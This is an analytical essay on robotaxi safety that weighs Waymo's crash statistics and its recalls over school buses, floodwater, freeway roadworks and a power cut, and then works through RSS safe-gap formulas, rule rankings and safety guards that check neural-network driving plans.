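Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that comparing cars full of expensive sensors with an average fleet, which includes old cars and distracted drivers, mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data weaken this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers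 and 90% lower than for drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance.

Empty cars are a more serious complication, because about half the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' police-reportable driverless crashes had nobody inside who could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 28% of driverless cars' crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. The share was 44% for driverless cars with people aboard, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its airbag figures show a similar reduction. That is a good defence of the airbag figures, but empty cars probably still account for some of the reduction in injuries.

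Crash types are better evidence of predictability than crash totals. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 implied by its benchmark. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an implied 169, the smallest reduction of any type Waymo lists. Teoh and colleagues, who separate rear-end crashes by which vehicle hit the other, found that Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo cars 40% less often, although that estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with no difference.

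Drivers may rear-end robotaxis because they fail to foresee when the cars will brake, but a car can also do little about an inattentive driver behind it, however predictably it brakes. Jang found that automated cars in rear-end crashes were no more likely to be standing still than human-driven cars (52% against 65%). This doesn't rule out unexpected braking as a cause, because a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the one behind hits it.

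Deaths remain the largest gap in the evidence. Waymo gives no separate figure for them because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result, so readers can't apply the 275-million-mile test using its page. Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in their 50 million miles, which by the rule of three puts the upper bound at 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Their figures imply a rate of about 2.2 for human drivers in the same places. The fleet's true rate could therefore be nearly three times the human one, and a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of recording no deaths over that distance.

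These results also don't carry over to snow, freeways or any particular version of the software, since Waymo pools data from all its releases. They don't apply to other companies either. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that the others don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that such dashboards can understate edge cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

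### Why openness might raise the need for explanation

The argument that connects open roads with explanation has three premises:

1. Tests cannot cover every case that a vehicle will meet on an open road.
2. People must therefore foresee what it will do in cases that nobody has tested.
3. Knowing the vehicle's reasons helps them to do so.

The first premise is the most secure. New types of encounter keep occurring, and measuring rare harms takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Tests also reveal failures that nobody was looking for. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such failures in simulation and test-track trials of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. That system had only 6 of the 14 driving competencies tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, so we can infer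 little from it about how many failures remain hidden in a mature system.

The second premise is stronger for people who approve, supervise and repair these vehicles than for people who only share a street with them. An engineer deciding whether to release software in a new city has to predict how the vehicle will behave in untested cases, and so does an official who approves the release. A cyclist can sometimes manage without predicting what the vehicle will do, if it leaves enough room and changes speed gently.

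A hypothetical robotaxi slows down on the same street every Saturday, when there is a market. It might do so because its map marks the street as a market on Saturdays, or because it detects a crowd. Watching it every Saturday for a year wouldn't reveal which reason is correct. If it responds to the crowd, it would also slow down for a street party on a Tuesday, but if it relies on the map, it wouldn't. Predicting what the car will do at the party therefore requires knowing why it slows down on Saturdays, as well as that it does.

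Many people would accept a good average safety record. They take medicines whose workings nobody fully understands, and pedestrians have never been able to inspect a human driver's mind. If a robotaxi injures far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, keeping it off the road until its decisions can be explained would leave more people hurt. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones.

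This is a strong case against requiring explanations before any service starts, but it is weaker once something changes, such as the software. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles, or one every 90 million. If a software update tripled that rate, a fleet covering 3 million miles a week would still average only one such crash every ten weeks, and it would take several to distinguish a real deterioration from bad luck. Meanwhile, every car with the update would have the same fault, whereas a human driver's bad habit affects only that driver's driving. Engineers who know why the software acts as it does might find the fault before enough crashes occur to reveal it.

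Like explanations, near misses and simulated drives can give early warning. They accumulate much faster than injuries, and a company can count them without knowing the reasons behind them. Crash averages emerge too slowly to be enough by themselves, and explanations are one of several good supplements.

A harder objection to the third premise is that reasons help only if they are true and general. If the market-street robotaxi reports that it detected a crowd when it was following its map, people who believe it will wrongly predict how it will behave at the Tuesday party, and with more confidence than if they had heard nothing. A true reason can also be too specific to be useful. "The car stopped because of the pattern of light on this windscreen at 8.14" might be accurate, but it wouldn't help anyone predict what will happen at 8.15. The two requirements may also conflict for a large neural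 network, because a complete account of a decision could be too long to use, while a short one may leave out the part that matters next time.

The best reply is to accept this and rewrite the premise so that only true, general reasons count. Researchers can then test an explanation by showing it to one group of people, showing another group only the vehicle's past behaviour, and asking both to predict what the vehicle will do in new cases. If the explanation doesn't improve the predictions, it has failed, however sensible it sounds. The metro's braking formula would pass easily, because it determines what the train does in every case it covers. Experiments are needed to find out whether the reasons driving software produces are true. Until those reasons pass, the argument supports a need for explanation but doesn't show that anyone can meet it.

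### What a geofence closes and what it leaves open

A company can also reduce the number of untested cases by enforcing an operational design domain, which limits where and when its cars drive. A geofence is a boundary on the vehicle's digital map, and the planning software rejects any route that crosses it. Under a weather limit, when rain or fog passes a threshold, the company keeps its cars off the road, and a car already driving looks for a safe place to stop.

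These limits make the road less open in some useful ways. Engineers can drive the same junctions thousands of times, so the layout holds fewer surprises, and they can exclude conditions they have little data on. The cities in Waymo's comparison get little or no snow. During the years that Teoh and colleagues studied, Waymo's driverless cars also stayed off freeways, where human drivers had 22% of their police-reported crashes. Residents inside the boundary see the cars often enough to learn some of their typical behaviour.

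A geofence limits where a robotaxi can drive but, unlike the fence around a mine, doesn't keep other people out. Anyone may walk or drive into the area, and the company has no more control over the streets inside it than over those outside. Even in the best-mapped district of the city, a delivery rider can invent a new way round a traffic jam.

The limits can themselves cause surprises, because people outside the car can't see them. The driver behind can't tell that a robotaxi turned off the obvious route because the boundary was 50 metres ahead, or that it is pulling over because the rain has passed a threshold. Weather can also change faster than a fleet can get off the road.

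When a company changes where its cars operate, it has to collect much of its safety evidence again. Waymo operates in more than ten US cities, according to Infobae, but its comparison with human drivers covers only five areas. In Atlanta its cars had driven 8.6 million miles without a crash causing serious injury or death. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of such crashes there is 0.35 per million miles. This is above the human benchmark of 0.22, so Atlanta's record alone cannot yet show an improvement. The far longer record in Phoenix makes a good result in Atlanta more likely, but how much more depends on whether the cars drive well in Phoenix for reasons that also hold in Atlanta.

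## Robotaxi failures around school buses, floods, roadworks and a power cut

Knowing why the cars acted as they did matters at least as much when they drive badly. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's robotaxis passed stopped school buses, entered floodwater, drove into closed freeway lanes and halted during a power cut. These cases became public because something went wrong, so they can't be used to work out how often Waymo's cars crash, and they don't overturn the injury rates above. But most of them have an official record of what Waymo thought the cause was, what it changed and what its cars did next.

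### School buses

Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the driver's side, is extended. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of such a bus and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and drove away past the stop arm. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation because of this manoeuvre, as its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records. Atlanta's schools reported six such cases between May and November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The Austin school district had documented 19 since the start of its school year, according to KSAT's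 *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

Waymo first said that the Atlanta car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not visible, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* In December, Waymo described a different cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the manufacturer fills in and the regulator publishes. Waymo's software had long included features to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes registered that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path. The older features had not caused this behaviour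 before, so testing them and the new prediction software separately might well have missed it.

This explanation is useful because it gives a mechanism and a starting date, but it doesn't cover everything. Waymo tied only 12 citations to this cause, all between 25 September and 14 November. Atlanta's count of six cases begins in May, before the August release, so some of them may have had another cause. It is also unclear from the form whether the mechanism explains the manoeuvre in Atlanta.

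Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a correction across its fleet that makes cars prioritise staying still for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. It then filed a recall, a formal notice of a safety defect, for 3,067 vehicles, all of which it owned and had already updated. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

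On 1 December, a Waymo car passed an Austin school bus whose lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, the school district's police chief said in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025). By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026), although Waymo had tested its software around the district's buses in December. Nineteen of the violations occurred in roughly three months and the other five in the next eight weeks, which included the winter holidays. The numbers are too small to tell whether the rate fell, but the violations continued.

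The district had asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children get on and off buses. Waymo refused, a district spokesman said in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The safety specialist Phil Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating when it has documented proof that its cars are breaking the law. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

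### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

One of the later Austin cases was largely unrelated to the fault that Waymo had corrected. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs it from video. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a bus was picking up children with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus.

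The Waymo car's software sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went by, and the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

Six vehicles passed the bus, and only one was a robotaxi. People make this mistake too, though we can't tell from one bus whether people or robotaxis make it more often. But a confusing screen or poor training could mislead many of Waymo's remote assistants and so affect its whole fleet, as a faulty software update could. According to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how robotaxi companies use remote assistants.

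Investigators have not yet determined why the assistant answered "No". The picture may have been poor, or the assistant may have misread the scene or the question. Another question is how much weight the software should give to a single answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software is 90% sure the signals are active, and that assistants answer correctly 98% of the time. Of 1,000 such buses, 900 have active signals, and assistants wrongly answer "No" for 18 of them. They correctly answer "No" for 98 of the other 100. So 18 of the 116 "No" answers, or about 16%, are wrong.

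If a car drove off after every "No", it would be wrong about one time in six, even though its assistants were nearly always right. When an answer contradicts the sensor data, waiting or asking a second person would be safer. The delay might annoy the driver behind, but buses rarely stop for long.

Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to check whether the remedy had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) explains that most of the violations NHTSA is examining came after the date by which Waymo said every car had the remedy. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

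That is fairly good evidence of improvement. Excluding the summer holidays, the period still includes about four months of school, in which Austin alone would have recorded around ten violations at the winter's pace. However, some violations never lead to a citation, and a later change may explain more of the improvement than the November 2025 correction that NHTSA is examining.

### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and kept going. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the water swept the car into Salado Creek.

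The car's perception system had therefore worked at least well enough to flag the danger. Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on higher-speed roads. That is what the car did, not why it did it, and the form's separate field for the cause is blank. The software may have underestimated the depth, in which case it might make the same error on slow streets. Slow streets might be fine if it instead gave too much weight to the danger of stopping in fast traffic. Without knowing the cause, nobody outside Waymo could predict where another car would drive into water.

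As a first remedy, on the same day, the company restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a final remedy when it filed. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the regulator's reply of 11 May, required an amended report describing the final remedy.

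These limits don't change how the cars drive, so they work only if the company can forecast where water will collect. On 20 May, a newspaper reporter in Atlanta rode in a Waymo car that drove through flooded streets several times before leaving her stranded. Another car stalled in the city with water near its headlights. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, but soon resumed it in some of those cities.

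Flooding disrupted Waymo's service again on 18 November, this time in San Francisco. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before it paused service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Even so, one car blocked a flooded intersection and the storm disabled another elsewhere. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, describes traffic jams behind cars that could not get through the water. Those cars would have looked the same from behind whether the software had stopped them before they reached deep water or the water had disabled them. In the first case, the software had avoided the danger seen in San Antonio but blocked the street; in the second, the original problem remained.

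### Closed freeway lanes

In Phoenix in April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past freeway ramp closure signs and into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane and into active roadworks. A passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that in one incident that month his car sped up despite warning signs and flashing lights, and that he and his fiancée thought they were going to die. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway.

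In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. Software that can't recognise roadworks should do worst where the signs or cones are unusual, but the wrong priorities could lead a car into even a perfectly marked site if there were another hazard nearby. Waymo says the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs, but it leaves both possibilities open for the seven Bay Area cars.

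A software update for the 3,871 recalled vehicles improved their recognition of roadworks, gave roadworks higher priority and slowed the car when it might already be among them. Waymo also took steps to better identify planned closures and let remote assistants do more if a car entered one. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and every driverless vehicle had the new software by 29 June.

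On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. Waymo says nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. An officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses robotaxis in the state, banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and that Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

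The wording of the June remedy may help explain the Interstate 280 incident. Waymo said it had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". No account of the police slowdown mentions roadworks. If there were none, the improvement might not have applied, even though the cars needed to stay behind the police just as much.

Fixing two suspected causes at once is sensible when people are working on the road. But if the failure returns, engineers will know less about where to look than if they had tested each fix separately.

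### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused Waymo cars to stop in the middle of city streets. In a similar event in China in April 2026, at least a hundred robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped abruptly in traffic. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) mentions both events, and CBS News lists the San Francisco stoppage among Waymo's problems, but neither gives a cause or a remedy.

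This failure differs from the others because no single car needed to do anything reckless to cause it. A car is being careful if it waits at a traffic light that has lost power until the way is clearly safe, or until a remote assistant confirms it. But when many cars do this at once, they block one another and everybody else.

Remote help could make this worse. In a hypothetical fleet, 40 assistants who each need 30 seconds to answer a question can handle 80 questions a minute, which may be ample on a normal day. If a power cut made 400 cars send a question at once, the last car would wait five minutes, probably in a traffic lane, and the street would jam even if every assistant answered correctly.

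When a metro train stops because it has lost its radio link, the signalling holds back the train behind it, but on a street other traffic keeps arriving. The usual explanation of why each car stopped is also of little help. Even if every car's log were complete and faithful, an engineer could read them all without finding a fault, because the harm came from the number of cars that stopped together. To predict the next jam, the company would have to ask what else could affect hundreds of its cars in the same few minutes, such as a mobile network failure or a large public event. CBS News reports that Waymo's cars also disrupted traffic during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks.

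### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. Here, by contrast, the car may have done exactly what its designers intended. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), another preliminary report, says the girl got out of a car in a queue and quickly crossed the road between two vehicles. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone and braked before hitting her. She had minor injuries. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

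Waymo claims that its car had slowed to below 6 mph when it hit her, and that in its model a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's report gives no impact speed and doesn't assess the comparison. If both cars started at 17 mph and braked at 7 metres per second squared, Waymo's car would have had to brake only 0.3 seconds earlier to produce that difference. Slowing to 6 mph takes 3.6 m and slowing to 14 mph takes 1.3 m, and a car at 17 mph covers the extra 2.3 m in 0.3 seconds.

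Starting speed matters as much as reaction time. For steady braking at a rate *b* over a distance *d*, the starting speed *v* and the impact speed *u* are related by:

*v*² − *u*² = 2*bd*

With Waymo's figures, the left side is 17² − 6² = 253. A car braking just as hard over the same distance would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had started at less than √253, or about 15.9 mph. A 15 mph limit had ended about 40 feet before the point of impact. Comparing the car with a human driving at the same speed therefore leaves out the choice of speed. This doesn't prove that a slower car would have avoided hitting her, because it would have been somewhere else when she ran out.

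NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). An accurate record of the braking wouldn't answer this, because investigators need to know whether the software took any of those things into account when it chose a speed of 17 mph.

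### Whether the stated causes could predict the next failure

All three recalls had a remedy in place on every affected car before a similar event occurred.

| Failure | Remedy in place on all cars | Next similar event with a known date | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | 17 November 2025 | 1 December 2025 | 14 |
| Entering floodwater | 20 April 2026 (driving limits only) | 20 May 2026 | 30 |
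| Entering freeway roadworks | 29 June 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 129 |

The time between a remedy and the next repeat failure can't be used to rank the remedies, because storms, school days and roadworks occur at different rates. A repeat also doesn't prove that Waymo misidentified the cause, since a different fault can produce the same behaviour. On 12 January, the software stopped the car for the bus, and the violation came after a person's answer.

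Failures of perception, rules and remote advice need different explanations. If the software missed a sign, engineers need to know which features of the sign it missed, so they can vary those features in simulation and find other signs it would miss. If one rule wrongly outweighed another, they need to know which two rules conflicted and where else they could conflict. If a remote assistant gave a wrong answer, they need to know what the assistant saw, how the question was worded and what the car does when the answer contradicts its sensors. The description "the car failed to stop for a school bus" fits all three failures, so engineers can't use it to decide what to test next.

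The cause Waymo gave for the school bus failures is the most general it has published. Engineers can use it to find other situations where a car should stay still even though it seems to be in a priority vehicle's way, such as when a fire engine arrives at an accident. But it would not have led them to consider lowered railway crossing arms, which Audacy says Waymo cars have also driven past in Austin.

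With both the school buses and the San Antonio flood, the cars detected a reason to stop, slowed or stopped, and then drove on. Anyone who had noticed this in December 2025 could have asked what else the software might detect and then drive past or into. This is easier to see in hindsight, and the two failures may have unrelated causes in the software. Waymo's engineers may also know far more than the recall forms contain, but school districts and state officials generally have to rely on what the company tells them.

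California's DMV requires Waymo to show that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other situations before they return to freeways. The DMV therefore doesn't have to judge whether Waymo's explanation is true, but a demonstration covers only the situations that somebody thought to include. Understanding what caused a failure is one of the best ways to choose those situations.

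## Driving rules that fix behaviour in advance

A company can fix part of its cars' behaviour in advance by writing rules that apply whatever path the neural network produces. If a car always keeps a certain gap and never enters a junction on a red light, other people can rely on that behaviour without knowing how the network works. Metro trains keep their distance by such a rule, but a rule for roads has to allow for drivers the company doesn't control.

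### A safe gap behind the car in front

The best-known rules of this kind come from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is an attempt to express drivers' legal duty of reasonable care in mathematics. It starts from five common-sense rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where the view is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

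The rule about the car in front becomes a formula with six quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s | Rear car's software controls it |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s | Engineers measure it |
| a | Most the rear car may accelerate while responding | 2 m/s² | Rear car's software limits it |
| b_min | Least braking the rear car then applies | 4 m/s² | Rear car's software commands it, if the tyres grip |
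| v_f | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s | Rear car's sensors estimate it |
| b_max | Hardest braking by the front car | 8 m/s² | Assumption |

Suppose the front car suddenly brakes at b_max. It travels v_f²/(2b_max) before it stops. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and, in the worst case, is speeding up throughout, so it covers v_r·ρ + ½aρ². It is now moving at v_r + aρ, and braking from that speed takes another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min). The gap has to cover the difference between the two cars' stopping distances:

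d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max))

The "max" is there because the result can be negative when the front car is much faster, and a gap can't be less than zero. With the example values:

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), this is about two seconds of driving. If the front car could brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it would stop in 20 m instead of 25, and the rear car would need a gap of 45.4 m. Other changes make a bigger difference:

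| One change to the example | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Rear car can count on braking at only 3 m/s², as on a wet road | 58.8 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| Rear car takes 1.5 s to respond | 73.4 m |

RSS also specifies what the rear car does when the gap is too small. After the response time, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it is standing still and the gap is too small, it must not set off.

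Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying these rules never hits the car in front. Before any such collision, the gap must shrink to *d*. At that point the rear car still has just enough room to stop, even if the front car brakes at b_max, and the rules require the rear car to brake. The same argument applies the next time the gap shrinks to *d*.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objected that RSS's rules were not in formal logic, so nobody could derive their consequences systematically. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used theorem-proving software to check the safety proof for cars following one another, and showed how to turn the checked model into code that keeps the proven property.

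### What the rule assumes about other people

The proof holds only if the front car brakes no harder than b_max and doesn't reverse. If the rear car keeps its 40.4 m gap but the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the front car stops in 5 m less than the rule allowed for. In the worst case, the rear car hits it at √(2 × 4 × 5) ≈ 6.3 m/s, or about 23 km/h. The rear car could avoid the collision by braking at 4.4 m/s² instead of 4, which most cars can do on a dry road, but the proof no longer rules a collision out.

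A car cannot determine how hard the car ahead can brake, so its rules must assume a maximum, b_max. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that a very high b_max covers more cases but makes the car extremely defensive, and that an infinite one treats every car ahead as if it were standing still. A higher b_max also requires longer gaps, which reduce road capacity. If cars 5 m long all travelled at 20 m/s, a lane could carry about 1,590 an hour with gaps of 40.4 m, but about 1,020 with gaps of 65.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to choose values such as b_max.

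IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, covers these assumptions. A presentation by its working group (IEEE, 2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. The standard lists the assumptions that a developer must consider in each of several common scenarios. When the automated car is following another, the developer must assume a maximum rate at which the car ahead might brake. When another car is behind it, the developer must consider how fast that driver might accelerate, how weakly they might brake and how long they might take to respond.

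The standard requires these limits but doesn't give their values. When the group made its presentation, it knew of only two relevant numbers in regulation. Germany allowed an automated car to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a United Nations rule on automated lane keeping treated braking by the automated car itself as an emergency manoeuvre if it exceeded 5 m/s².

The value chosen for pedestrian speed matters a great deal. One study in IEEE's review found that people crossing junctions against the rules moved at 1.8 m/s on average and 4.6 m/s at most. Someone hidden behind a van, 2 m from the robotaxi's path, would reach it in 1.1 seconds at the average speed and in 0.4 seconds at the maximum, which is less than the response time in the example above. The review also gives a running speed of 12.4 m/s, about the peak speed of the fastest sprinters. A car that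 assumed someone could run out from behind every van at that speed would barely move.

Two companies can both follow IEEE 2846 and still choose different values, so their cars may behave differently on the same street. According to the IEEE working group's web page, a 2024 guide describes ways to find suitable values. The page also states that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

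The assumptions can instead vary with the traffic. *Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors*, from the chip company NVIDIA, describes a monitor that estimates everywhere nearby road users could plausibly go and widens the estimate when its recent predictions have been poor. This should obstruct traffic less than fixed worst-case assumptions, but it makes the car somewhat less predictable, because an official can no longer calculate its minimum gap from a published formula.

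### Which rule gives way

A car on the street sometimes can't obey every rule at once. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy propose deciding in advance which rule gives way (*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, 2019). Their "rulebook" is a set of rules ranked by priority. For each rule, a path gets a score for how badly it breaks that rule, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, so a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible. When every rule has its own rank, the software compares paths on the top rule first and uses a lower rule only to break a tie.

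One of their simplified examples has an obstruction in the lane. Suppose the line beside the lane is solid, so that crossing it is normally illegal:

| Path | Blocked? | Crosses the line? | Too close to the obstruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | Yes | No | Yes |
| Squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
| Move out over the line | No | Yes | No |

Suppose a car meets an obstruction in its lane. The highest-ranked rule is not to get blocked, so the car can't drive straight ahead. It squeezes past within its lane if staying in the lane outranks keeping clear of the obstruction, and crosses the line if the order is reversed. Censi and colleagues at first leave these two rules unranked, which lets each developer choose, but until someone ranks them, two cars can follow the same rulebook and take different paths.

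A ranking of driving rules makes the car's choice predictable to anyone who has read the ranking and knows what the car's sensors detect. It also allows faithful explanations, such as "The car crossed the line because it would otherwise have passed too close to the van", if the software used the ranking to choose the path. Waymo's first remedy for its school bus failures changed a priority of this kind. With a published rulebook, a school district could have looked for the conflict between rules before a child was near the bus.

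Strict rankings can also produce odd behaviour. If the rule requiring 1 m of clearance ranks above the rule against crossing a solid line, a car that could pass with 95 cm while staying in its lane would cross the line to gain 5 cm. The developer can prevent this by changing the threshold or adding a rule, but has to think of the case first.

The order also involves moral and legal judgements. In another example, a car that can't stop must hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. Censi and colleagues put avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding others, so the car stays in its lane and hits the object. Many people might accept that choice if the object were a fallen box, but not if it were a person. Censi and colleagues say that such priorities should ideally come from national regulations based on public debate.

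### Checking what a neural network proposes

Rules can also govern a car when a neural network plans its path. Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025) propose a separate checker to supervise learned planning software. A checker with a few written rules is much easier to test than the network.

A checker can catch only the faults it tests for. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), the network proposes a path covering the next four seconds. One test checks for likely collisions at five moments within the first second, and others check that the end of the path is on a road and within 1.5 m of the centre of a lane. A path that clipped the pavement halfway and then returned to the lane could pass both endpoint tests.

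*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that checks the final command instead of the path. The guard has five rules, covering obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering too sharply at speed. The obstacle rule uses an RSS-style stopping distance. Each rule limits how much the car may accelerate or steer, and if the network's command exceeds a limit, the guard replaces it with the nearest allowed command.

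For a red light, the guard first works out the highest speed from which the car could still stop in the available distance. With illustrative values of 18 m and a braking rate of 4 m/s², that speed is √(2 × 4 × 18) = 12 m/s. The guard subtracts the car's current speed and divides by a scaling value, here 5 m/s. At 15 m/s, the result is (12 − 15)/5 = −0.6. On a scale from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle), the car must therefore brake with at least 60% of full force, even if the network proposed gentle acceleration. At 10 m/s the limit would be +0.4, so gentle acceleration could go ahead. (The real guard relaxes the limit when it isn't sure that the light is red.)

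As with the metro's braking formula, the reason given for each intervention is the actual reason, but it doesn't explain why the network proposed accelerating towards a red light. An engineer repairing the network would still have to find that out.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard in simulation on an existing driving network, which they left unchanged. They used 100 pairs of short routes and ran each route three times. Both routes in a pair contained the same hazard, one with familiar objects and the other with unfamiliar objects or layouts.

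| Result | Network alone | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success on familiar routes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Success on unfamiliar routes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a collision with another vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes with a collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes on which the car drove too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard helped most where the network was least reliable. In one test, the network drove at a wall painted to look like open road, and the guard braked because radar detected something solid. But if the collision figures come from the 300 unfamiliar runs, as they appear to, pedestrian collisions fell from 19 to 9, and some of that drop could be chance. The figures for the network alone come from a public leaderboard rather than from runs by the same team. The experiment also used no real car or driver.

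But the guard made the car drive too slowly more often, a problem the network alone already had on most routes. The guard can only slow the car or limit its steering, so it can't find a way round an obstacle. In one test, the network headed into the oncoming lane and no allowed command was left, so the guard kept the car stopped until the test timed out.

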